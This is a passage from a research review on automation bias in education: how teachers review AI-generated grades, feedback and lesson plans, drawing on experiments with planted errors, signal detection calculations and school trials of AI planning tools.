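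| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The widely reported figure of 22% is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by the 1.38 for a colleague's harsh grade. The adjustment accounts for the teacher's subject, county, age, experience and similar characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or 14%. With or without the adjustment, the AI label lowered the student's grade by no more than 0.30 marks out of ten.

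The label made no clear difference for lenient grades. This estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that includes an increase of 0.30, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on whether the grade was harsh or lenient. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore too broad.

Most of the uncorrected error had little to do with AI. On average, teachers left nearly half of the original error uncorrected when they thought a colleague had given the harsh grade, and almost two thirds when they thought a colleague had given the lenient one. Anchoring on the suggested 5 probably explains some of this. But no group graded the work without seeing a suggested grade, so some teachers may have disagreed with the researchers about what the work deserved.

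The AI label seemed to matter most for harsh grades among teachers below the median age of 51 (a difference of 0.46), those with a postgraduate degree (0.44), those who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49) and humanities teachers (0.53). For older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, less technologically confident teachers and science and maths teachers, the effect was small and not statistically significant. In the Monash statement, Megalokonomou calls this pattern "counterintuitive and concerning" because the teachers who showed the clearer effect may be the ones promoting AI in schools. However, a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another doesn't establish that the groups differ, and Goulas and colleagues urge caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for age.

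They explain that teachers let a harsh AI grade stand when they consider the AI competent. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades. This is weak evidence, because teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing their own grade, and someone who had just accepted an AI's grade might rate the AI more highly to justify it. Teachers also rated human graders as more able than AI graders in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it was more competent.

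Teachers corrected the AI's harsh grades less than a colleague's, even though they were, on average, slightly against letting AI grade. Their mean willingness to allow it was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5.

The task required almost no expertise because the list showed which answers were right. Lack of knowledge therefore can't explain the result, which makes it more worrying in one way. But no real student would be treated unfairly, and half the teachers finished the whole survey in about seven minutes or less. Teachers might take more care with a pupil they know, or less care when they have 30 scripts to mark that evening.

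### When the AI is usually right

The Greek teachers saw only wrong grades, so the experiment doesn't show whether the teachers who corrected the most would also have overruled correct grades. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to both correct and wrong AI output. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor's praise was effective. Praise counted as effective if it credited a student's specific effort instead of just saying "good job". In most rounds, participants also saw a verdict from GPT-4, which was right on 16 of every 20 items. The table shows how often participants were wrong.

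| Group and type of item | No AI verdict shown | AI verdict | AI verdict with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, items the AI got wrong | 52% | 66% | 75% |
| Tutors, items the AI got right | 25% | 21% | 16% |
| Public, items the AI got wrong | 54% | 76% | 80% |
| Public, items the AI got right | 22% | 13% | 12% |

On the items that GPT-4 got wrong, tutors erred 66% of the time when they saw its verdict and 52% of the time when they didn't, so seeing the verdict added only 14 percentage points. These items were hard for people even without the AI, which is bad for human review because reviewers are least able to help where the model fails.

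The bare verdict barely changed tutors' accuracy, which rose from 69.6% to 70.3%. In a set of 20 items, the verdict prevented about 0.7 errors where the AI was right and caused about 0.6 where the AI was wrong. Tutors would have scored 80% if they had accepted every verdict. The public followed the AI more often and reached 74%.

Tutors' greater scepticism protected them from some of the AI's mistakes, but they lost more by rejecting its correct verdicts. Written reasons made both groups more likely to accept the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

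These tutors were 22 on average and judged only one narrow kind of response, so experienced teachers might do better with lesson plans. Even so, a detection rate means little without a count of the good material teachers reject, because a teacher who rejects every draft catches every error.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both. The researchers recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan to score 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy, vocabulary and pacing. The raters first scored each video alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and said how far they agreed. In 26 valid test cases, the researchers had replaced the AI's score with one at least two points away on a five-point scale. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

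On average, raters disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, the largest possible on a five-point scale. The researchers had excluded planted errors that raters would need outside knowledge to recognise, but teachers may face such errors when reviewing real drafts.

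Raters caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too critical. This only loosely fits the Greek finding that unduly harsh AI judgements are harder to reject, because there were 9 generous errors and 17 critical ones, and no comparison with scores attributed to a person.

The errors that raters missed had little effect on their own scores, which they had already written down. Raters revised those scores in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the planted score.

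One video, on meiosis, wrongly placed DNA copying in prophase, a mistake much like the one in the invented cell division objectives. The AI flagged it, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video by themselves. One commented that they didn't know enough about the subject to judge. Automation bias can't explain why the raters missed the mistake, since they hadn't yet seen any AI advice.

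### Noticing an error without being able to fix it

Teachers notice some errors easily. *When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) studied 24 primary maths teachers who used three tools to make pictures for word problems, such as three trays with two cupcakes each. The researchers counted the objects in every image.

| How the teacher controlled the picture | Images with the right number of objects |
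|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 11 of 90 (12%) |
| Adjusting a layout before the AI drew the image | 70 of 117 (60%) |
| Adding, moving and deleting objects by hand | 91 of 93 (98%) |

Teachers' own ratings of how well the objects matched the problem rose in the same order, from 3.3 to 5.8 to 6.8 out of 7. With written instructions, 11 teachers abandoned promising images after spotting a mistake. Twelve said they often knew what was wrong but not how to ask for a correction, or whether a new request would cause another problem. Errors such as the wrong number of cupcakes were easy to spot, and teachers mainly had trouble correcting them.

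The 98% can't be attributed to direct editing alone, because that tool also used a different generator, which built each picture from separate objects, and its drafts may have been more accurate before anyone edited them. The figures also count all the images the AI generated, including ones that teachers rejected, so they don't show how many wrong pictures would have reached a class. Still, a teacher who sees a flaw and can't repair it has to discard the material or use it anyway.

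Records of real corrections have the opposite gap, because they show which errors people fixed but not which they missed. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors checked 3,617 messages that LearnLM, Google's AI model for education, had drafted for students. The tutors changed about a quarter of them. In one, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and a tutor changed it to 3.

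Reviewers in the trial found five factual errors, reported as 0.1% of all drafts, but they checked only the drafts that tutors had changed. Any error in the other 2,691 would have reached a student uncounted. The 0.1% figure is therefore a minimum, and the share of errors that tutors caught is unknown.

### Feedback on a learning goal

The experiment closest to writing objectives doesn't show simple deference to AI. Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, gave 273 trainee teachers at a German university a maths goal to revise. The goal was for students to "recognise a right-angled triangle and understand the Pythagorean theorem". The researchers had built in three mistakes. By their criteria, the goal lacked an activity verb, described instruction instead of learning, and combined several goals in one sentence.

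Each trainee received one of 30 feedback messages, ten each from experts, fellow students and GPT-4. The trainees didn't know who had written theirs. They guessed the source, rated the feedback and rewrote the goal.

| Actual source | Trainees who guessed it correctly | Mistakes identified per message, out of 3 | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 36% | 2.3 | 52% |
| Expert | 40% | 2.2 | 45% |
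| Fellow student | 46% | 1.2 | 42% |

With three options, random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so trainees could barely recognise the model's feedback. They seem to have guessed based on length more than quality, since the messages they attributed to experts were about 39 words longer than those they attributed to AI.

Jacobsen and colleagues found no link between whether trainees believed AI had written their feedback and how often they followed it, which suggests that trainees did not simply defer to AI. They did rate feedback lower when they believed AI had written it. Among trainees who received the model's feedback, those who thought a fellow student had written it rated its usefulness 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale than those who recognised it as AI. The only significant predictor of how much of the feedback trainees followed was its quality, which the researchers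 had coded by features such as specific comments, explanations and suggestions for improvement.

So trainees held the AI's authorship against the feedback when rating it, but apparently not when using it. They also left almost half of the model's suggestions unused. This is evidence against the idea that teachers adopt whatever an AI proposes, though it has several weaknesses:

- The instructions told trainees to implement the feedback and not their own idea of a learning goal. Following a suggestion was therefore partly obedience, and leaving one out may have been an oversight and not a considered rejection.
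- The suggestions that the researchers tracked addressed real mistakes. Trainees had no planted bad advice to reject, so the experiment shows whether they could use good advice and not whether they could resist bad advice.
- High-quality feedback told trainees more clearly what to change. A clear and detailed suggestion that was wrong might have been just as easy to follow.
- The analysis of what predicted uptake included only 160 trainees, and their beliefs about the source were guesses that the researchers hadn't assigned. A modest effect of those beliefs could have gone undetected.

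The German and Greek results are compatible. The Greek teachers were told the supposed source, and the only advice they got was a wrong number. The German trainees had to guess the source, and they got mostly sound suggestions with reasons. Knowing that advice is labelled as AI might make people more reluctant to correct a wrong number but have little effect on how they use a well-explained suggestion. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning source labels to good and bad feedback on the same learning goal.

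### Flawed lesson plans

No published study appears to have planted errors in AI-written learning objectives or lesson plans and measured how many of the errors teachers find. The closest is *The Effects of Using Generative Artificial Intelligence for Instructional Planning*, a poster by Chen-Saar, Sidi and Brann from the 2026 Chais conference on learning technologies in Israel. It is about metacognitive monitoring, which is how accurately people judge their own performance as they work.

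The 90 teachers in the study evaluated an existing lesson plan with deliberate flaws, rather than writing or reviewing plans of their own. For each criterion in a rubric, they rated how flawed the plan was, justified the rating and said how confident they were in the justification. The researchers randomly assigned them to do this with or without generative AI. Experts scored the justifications so the researchers could compare how well the teachers had done with how well they thought they had done.

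Chen-Saar and colleagues expected AI to improve teachers' performance slightly and to make them overconfident. Teachers in the AI group were modestly more confident after adjusting for teaching experience and interest (p = 0.043). The reported statistics imply that this analysis included about 73 of the 90 teachers. The higher confidence would be overconfidence only if AI didn't help teachers find more of the flaws. The poster had no results yet on performance or the accuracy of teachers' self-assessment.

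Teachers in the study used AI to help them review the plan, and nothing in the description suggests that they thought AI had written it. Even the full results could therefore show only whether a chatbot is good at helping teachers review a plan, not whether teachers are too lenient with a chatbot's drafts.

Two further experiments are also about grading, so they do not fill the gap. Both are listed in the American Economic Association's registry of trials, the AEA RCT Registry. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* describes a survey experiment on how context and explanations affect teachers' use of AI-suggested grades. *Teacher Biases and AI* describes an experiment on whether access to a chatbot changes how teachers mark real students' work.

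### From grades to curriculum

The experiments on grades and scores apply best to the parts of a lesson plan that have a right answer, such as the date of a treaty, the answer key to a quiz or the stage at which a cell copies its DNA. Even for these parts, teachers could correct errors at quite different rates than in the experiments. Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss visible grading errors are even less likely to notice subtler flaws in AI-generated teaching material. This is plausible, because a lesson plan doesn't come with a list showing which statements are true. But a teacher has a stronger reason to get her own lesson right than to regrade an imaginary student's exercise correctly, and she may notice a mistake when she prepares or teaches the lesson.

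The 22% figure in particular is weak evidence about planning. It compares an AI's harsh grade with the same grade from a colleague, but a teacher who asks a chatbot for objectives would often otherwise have written them herself.

Many curriculum decisions have no clear correct answer like the fair grade of 8. Before they saw any AI scores, the 12 raters in Taiwan agreed only moderately on the same videos (0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa). Dong and colleagues therefore had a researcher decide the "correct" scores, but that researcher had read the AI's comments. Some of the mistakes in the German learning goal are also debatable. The researchers counted it as lacking an activity verb, but many lists of verbs for the lowest Bloom level include "recognise". A teacher who leaves such a goal unchanged may have missed an error or may be applying a different standard.

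Researchers can test whether teachers correct a wrong objective by giving them the facts about a class that make it wrong. For example, if a teacher knows that her class has never read a research paper, almost anyone would agree that "Critique two research papers" is a poor objective without any preparation. This test would measure whether teachers apply what they know about a class to a well-written draft. It couldn't settle questions on which good teachers might disagree, such as whether a history unit should spend its last week on causes or consequences.

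Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers read harsh grading as a sign of competence. If teachers read difficulty the same way, they might be slower to reject a learning objective that is too hard for the class than one that is too easy, though this is speculation. Researchers could test this by planting equal numbers of both kinds and attributing half of each to a colleague.

The experiments also provide very little evidence on whether reviewers would notice missing material, such as the microscope learning objective absent from the cell division unit, because the wrong grades, verdicts and scores were all on the screen, where a reviewer could compare them with the work.

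## Conditions that weaken teachers' review

A teacher who catches a wrong fact in one plan may miss a similar one a week later because she is in a hurry, doesn't know the topic well or has got used to good drafts. Most of the evidence on when this happens comes from pilots, doctors and laboratory volunteers, and it doesn't all apply equally well to lesson planning.

### How automation bias arises

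In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied how people work with computers that monitor an aircraft and advise the pilot. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and press the correct button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marked point. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

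The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It didn't announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors).

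The students underestimated the aid's reliability at announcing events, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, so blind faith can't explain this. But those who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka also examined whether people who follow a wrong instruction have dismissed the contrary evidence or never looked at it. She asked 70 other students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. The students were told how reliable each source was. They mostly followed the more reliable one and had no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that commission errors happen mainly because people don't check. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the students were reading a scenario and weren't distracted by operating a joystick.

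Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the research and explained both kinds of error in terms of attention. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In the simulator, the joystick needed constant attention, so it was natural to leave the gauges to the aid. They found that automation bias depends on similar processes, and that experts were susceptible to both complacency and automation bias.

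A teacher who reviews a plan between lessons is in much the same position as the students, because she has pupils and emails to deal with immediately and the plan already looks finished. Checking may also take her longer. The students only had to glance at another part of the screen, while she may have to find the syllabus or remember which topics the class struggled with.

### Justified reliance and harmful deference

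Despite these errors, students in the simulator did better with the aid than without it. The table shows their average number of correct responses, with the 6.0 derived from the totals.

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 | +11.2 |
| 6 that the aid didn't announce | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 6.0 | 2.1 | −3.9 |
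| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | +5.0 |

In this experiment, people with the aid performed worse than people without it only on the events where the aid failed. Later accounts sometimes omit that limit. For example, Qadir and Mumtaz (2026) write in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* that people with reliable but imperfect aids performed worse than people without them.

The aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it got right and removed about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. At those rates, it would have stopped being useful once it got about one event in five wrong. This is a rough estimate, because people would probably rely less on a worse aid.

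Relying on a tool is justified when it is right so often that the errors further checking would prevent don't justify the effort. Deference is harmful when a teacher accepts an important flaw that she would have avoided or corrected without the tool. A teacher can do both with the same draft. She might reasonably skim the verbs in her objectives, which current models seldom get wrong, but she has much less reason to trust a model's assessment of whether her class is ready for the work.

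### Wrong advice from newer AI tools

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias persists with new AI tools, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. Much of the recent research is in medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

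Neither training nor the freedom to ignore the AI fully protected these doctors. However, no group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gap was harm. Some of the gap may exist because the first group didn't get help on three cases.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI advice. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below that baseline.

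### Rare errors

According to signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise, a careful teacher will find a smaller share of the remaining flaws as drafts improve, even if she is as good at judging them as before.

A teacher checking quiz questions one at a time suspects each, to some degree, of being wrong. Flawed questions usually seem more suspicious than sound ones, but an odd phrase can be correct and a wrong date can look fine. Her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between her average suspicion of flawed questions and of sound ones, measured in standard deviations. With d′ = 2, a randomly chosen flawed question seems more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one about 92% of the time.

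She also needs a threshold, which is how suspicious a question must seem before she rejects it. A low threshold catches more flaws but also rejects more sound questions. Let p be the share of questions that are flawed. If missing a flaw is exactly as bad as rejecting a sound question, these formulas give the best threshold and the resulting detection rate:

beta = (1 − p) / p

c = ln(beta) / d′

detection rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

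Beta is the odds that a question is sound. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the two averages. Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The formulas assume that suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for flawed and sound questions.

The detection rate is 84% when half the questions are flawed (beta = 1, c = 0, Φ(1) = 84%) and falls to 32% when 5% are flawed (beta = 19, c = 2.94/2 = 1.47, Φ(−0.47) = 32%).

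| Share of questions flawed | Best threshold (c) | Flaws detected | Sound questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 0.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 1.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

The teacher's sensitivity is the same in every row, but the number of sound questions she would have to reject to catch each flaw changes. Suppose she checks 1,000 questions, of which 50 are flawed. If she kept the threshold that was best when half were flawed, she would catch 42 flaws but reject 151 sound questions. With the higher threshold, she would catch 16 flaws and reject 6 sound questions, which would reduce her total mistakes (missed flaws plus rejected sound questions) from 159 to 40.

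However, missed flaws and needless rejections are rarely equally harmful. Replacing a sound question might take a minute, while a wrong answer key can mislead a whole class. Multiplying beta by the ratio of the harm from a needless rejection to the harm from a missed flaw accounts for this difference. The next table does this for the same 1,000 questions.

| Cost of a missed flaw, compared with a needless rejection | Flaws detected | Flaws caught, out of 50 | Sound questions rejected, out of 950 |
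|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 32% | 16 | 6 |
| 5 times as high | 63% | 32 | 45 |
| 10 times as high | 75% | 38 | 89 |
| 19 times as high | 84% | 42 | 151 |

A teacher who gives missed flaws their proper weight will reject many sound questions, which is a reasonable tradeoff. In practice, teachers may be too lenient, because they notice the extra work of a needless rewrite immediately but may never find out about a flaw they missed.

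The calculation also assumes that she reads every question. If good drafts lead her to skip some, she will detect even fewer flaws.

The evidence on rare errors is mixed and comes from laboratory volunteers. Skitka's results with students fit the theory fairly well. Students without the aid had to detect all 100 events themselves, and they missed almost none of the six critical ones. Students with the aid had to detect only those six themselves, because the aid announced the rest, and they missed 41% of them.

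By contrast, Beck and colleagues found no sign that a short run of good suggestions makes people careless. Some volunteers first saw three correct emissions figures and others saw three wrong ones, but both groups were about equally accurate on the next seven. But three figures may be too few to change anyone's habits, and a teacher may see hundreds of good drafts in a year.

Volunteers who were sceptical of AI behaved as if they had a lower threshold for rejecting a figure. They caught more wrong figures, rejected more correct ones and were more accurate overall. But four of the seven figures were wrong, which favours a suspicious reviewer. Their scepticism might have made them less accurate if only one figure in 20 had been wrong. For the same reason, detection rates from experiments with many errors probably overestimate how well reviewers do with drafts that contain few.

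### Time pressure and large batches

The evidence on time pressure comes from professionals outside teaching. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts made tumour cell estimates for 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with an AI's help. They had limited time for half the images in each round. The AI improved their accuracy overall and offset some of the harm that time pressure did when they worked alone.

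The researchers also found that wrong AI advice led the experts to abandon a correct estimate about 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger when wrong advice misled them. It's unclear what this would mean for a lesson plan, because most flaws in a plan can't be measured on a scale. Earlier studies disagree on whether people rely more or less on automation when they are short of time.

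Large batches reduce the time available for each item. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* cites older research on cytotechnologists, who look for abnormal cells on microscope slides. When their time per slide fell from 5 to 3.7 minutes, false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. The US Food and Drug Administration had nevertheless raised the daily workload from 100 slides to 200 for staff who used an automated imaging system.

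Varuvel Dennison et al. found that most users of Shiksha Copilot, a tool for teachers, made all their plans in a single day. A teacher who sets aside three hours to review 30 plans has six minutes for each, which may be enough to read a plan but not to check its answers or compare it with the syllabus. The cytotechnology research covers only time per slide, so it doesn't show whether boredom or fatigue makes the thirtieth plan riskier than the first.

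Beck and colleagues' volunteers sped up, from an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three figures to 48 on the rest. They may simply have learned the task. In the researchers' statistical model, people who took longer overall missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

### Weak subject knowledge

Expertise partly protects people against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

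| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced group did almost as well as the most experienced when the suggestions were correct, and much worse only when they were wrong. In a school, too, the plans a non-specialist approves may look as sound as a specialist's as long as the drafts are good, so nobody learns which reviewer would catch an error.

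The difficulty of the case matters as well as the person's experience. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, an older study of liver cancer, pathologists working alone classified 76% of the hardest cases correctly. With a computer model's help, they got 95% right when the model was correct and 31% when it was wrong. On easier cases, they got 92% right alone and 65% when the model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern in other research, with people deferring more to an AI as its output gets harder to check.

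There is less evidence on teaching. In the experiment on judging praise, trained tutors followed wrong AI verdicts less often than members of the public did. But the raters in Taiwan missed the DNA copying error when they had no AI advice to follow, so reviewers with weak knowledge can probably miss a flaw even when they aren't deferring to a tool.

A physics teacher who has to cover a biology unit may be right to trust the model over her own judgment. If its biology is more accurate than hers, correcting every sentence that surprises her would probably add errors. She needs a reliable source to check the material against, such as the textbook or a biologist.

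### Fluent text

Language models write wrong statements in the same confident style as correct ones. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that the models' fluent explanations therefore seem more credible than they should, but doesn't test this. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect on automation bias a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

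The closest evidence is from the praise experiment, where people accepted more of the AI's wrong verdicts when these came with written reasons. Reasons also make it easier to see why a correct verdict is correct, so the result isn't purely about style. A direct test would put the same factual error into a polished plan and a clumsy one and compare how many teachers find it in each.

Fluent writing could weaken review in two ways. It might make teachers trust the whole draft more, which would raise their threshold for rejecting anything. It might also lower their sensitivity, because clumsy wording would no longer help them spot careless work. The second effect could be large. Suppose that, in the quiz example, 5% of questions are flawed and missing a flaw is 10 times as bad as rejecting a sound question. If sensitivity (d′) fell from 2 to 1, a teacher using the best threshold would catch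 44% of the flawed questions instead of 75%.

### Diffuse responsibility

When several people could catch an error, each may leave the job to someone else. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students who flew the simulator alone with 48 pairs. The pilot in each pair worked the controls, and both students were responsible for watching the gauges and map.

The pairs did no better than the students who flew alone. Across all conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people each missed events at that rate independently, a pair would miss only about 0.6 of the six. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so distraction may explain part of this result. A related NASA simulation with professional pilots found that two-person crews made these errors too, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

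In schools, a plan may pass through a software company, a curator, a head of department and a class teacher. The curator may assume that the teacher will catch anything that doesn't suit the class, while the teacher may take the curator's approval as proof that the science is right. The teacher's assumption is often reasonable, but if the curator has also relied on the teacher to check the science, it may go unchecked. There is little evidence from teachers on how often this happens.

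"Customisation bias" can also weaken a teacher's review. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) describes this bias, in which people trust an AI's output too much because they think it reflects their own knowledge or input. A teacher who chose the topic, Bloom level and length of a lesson may feel that she planned it, even if the model generated every example and activity.

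### Plans written mainly for compliance

For this condition there is some evidence from teachers themselves, since many Shiksha Copilot users needed their plans as paperwork.

If nobody will teach from a plan, a flaw in it does almost no harm, so it makes sense not to spend an evening reviewing it. This effect could be large. In the quiz example with 5% of questions flawed, the best detection rate falls from 32% to 10% if a missed flaw matters only a fifth as much as a needless rejection, even though the teacher is just as able to find flaws.

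If a teacher approves an AI-generated plan only to meet a deadline, someone may later teach from it. A supply teacher who finds the plan in the file has no way of knowing why the teacher approved it.

Research on mental workload reviewed by Ziadeh and Knoche suggests that people with no stake in a task often do the minimum. A small reward may not change this. Beck and colleagues offered half their volunteers a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, and the offer made no clear difference. But the bonus was only 75 pence, and the volunteers may already have been doing their best.

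### Losing the skill that review needs

Teachers who let AI do most of their planning may become worse at judging plans over time.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem for industrial automation in her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". As Qadir and Mumtaz summarise it, automation makes skilled human judgement more important. Once a machine does the routine work, operators mostly have to monitor it, which people do poorly, and take over when something goes wrong. But they have had little recent practice, so their skills have weakened when they need them for the hardest cases.

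A teacher who plans a unit on cell division from scratch has to decide which ideas matter most, predict what her students will confuse and estimate how long each part will take. She needs the same judgment to notice that an AI-drafted unit gives mitosis one lesson when her classes usually need two. If she stops planning units herself, she may gradually lose that judgment. A new teacher who has always started from AI drafts may never develop it, and she would have no earlier standard for noticing that she lacks it.

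Qadir and Mumtaz cite evidence of such a loss among students. Those who practised with generative AI did better during practice than students who had never used it, but 17% worse in exams taken without it. The AI's help had hidden the problem until the exam. Trainee teachers may face the same risk because they are also learning a skill, but the finding is weaker evidence about someone who has planned lessons for 20 years.

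Teachers who use AI-generated plans may keep their skills better than people who monitor machines, because they still deliver the lesson and see where students get stuck, while an operator gets little practice when the system works properly. Reading many good plans could even help a beginner who has no experienced colleague to learn from.

Researchers could test directly how planning with AI affects new teachers' skills by randomly assigning some to plan with it for a year and others to plan without it. At the end of the year, both groups would plan a unit unaided and review another containing deliberate errors. If the AI group did as well on both tasks, there would be much less reason to worry about their skills. If they planned worse but reviewed just as well, schools might decide that the time saved was worth the loss in planning skill.

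### Experts doing their own work

There is also evidence that automation bias is weaker among professionals doing familiar work. Ziadeh and Knoche looked into why studies of explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their recommendations) have produced conflicting results on automation bias. They counted nine studies that found it and four that did not.

In five of the studies that found automation bias, the participants were people recruited online for small payments, who did unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Another two tested people with relevant training on tasks that weren't part of their work. Three used experts and realistic tasks, and found much weaker evidence. The four studies that found no automation bias also used experts and realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review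 the AI's recommendations properly.

This is a serious reason not to apply laboratory results directly to teachers, but the evidence is limited. The groups add up to 10 studies with automation bias, not nine, and only a handful used experts on realistic tasks. Those studies differed from the others in both participants and tasks, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered. Many of the studies that found bias asked for predictions, which are harder to check than diagnoses.

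However, other research indicates that wrong suggestions can mislead experts even on tasks from their own profession. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, even the most experienced radiologists did far worse at rating mammograms when the suggestions were wrong. The doctors in Pakistan were also affected when diagnosing cases. But neither experiment involved real patients, so mistakes had no consequences.

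Studies of doctors at work are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which doctors who received a chatbot's assessments wrote clinical notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a serious error. The notes would also be similar if the chatbot's assessments mostly matched what the doctors would have written anyway.

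Doctors also edit AI-generated text much more than teachers edited finished plans in Shiksha Copilot. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real pilots, few clinicians adopted AI-drafted replies to patients, and nearly all the drafts needed edits before sending. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British family doctors, including 141 who used AI to write up consultations. Of these 141, 41% said they corrected nearly all the notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. These figures are self-reported, and many of the corrections may have been to style, since 44% found errors in only 10–30% of notes.

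A doctor who signs a consultation note knows the patient and was in the room. A biology teacher checking tomorrow's lesson for a class she knows well is in a similar position, because she knows enough to find errors and has a strong reason to look for them. If she approves a term of physics plans for the school's files, she lacks both the knowledge and the reason, and results from paid volunteers on unfamiliar tasks are probably a better guide to how well she will review them.

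## Effects on planning time, lesson quality and pupils

Experiments with planted errors measure how well people review material on a set task. Trials in schools show what happens when teachers plan with AI in their ordinary work and check the drafts as much as they normally would. Four of these trials randomly assigned teachers or schools to use AI.

| Trial | Classes | Tool | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
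| England, published in December 2024 | Science, ages 11 to 13 | ChatGPT with a user guide | 31% less planning time, no noticeable difference in quality |
| England, autumn 2025 | All subjects, ages 7 to 11 | Aila | 24% less preparation time, resources no worse |
| Turkey, spring 2025 | Middle and high schools | An assistant built on GPT-4o | Lower student motivation, no average change in exam results |
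| Bogotá, August to November 2025 | Maths, grades 6 to 9 | ShaIA, a planning platform, with training | Higher maths scores (preliminary) |

The English trials measured teachers' time and the quality of their resources, but not what pupils learned.

### Time saved in England

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in schools, commissioned both English trials, and the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) evaluated them. The first trial is now mostly of historical interest. According to *EEF* (2024), in the teachers' magazine Tes, 129 science teachers who planned with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing for their Year 7 and 8 classes, compared with 81.5 minutes for 130 teachers who planned without AI. The ChatGPT group used the tool for about a third of these lessons, most often to plan a single activity.

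The second trial tested Aila, Oak National Academy's lesson-planning assistant, for ten weeks. EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports a sample of 464 teachers in 108 schools. The EEF's project page lists 86 schools, which matches the original recruitment target. Teachers in the Aila group spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes less than the 3 hours 19 minutes spent by the other group.

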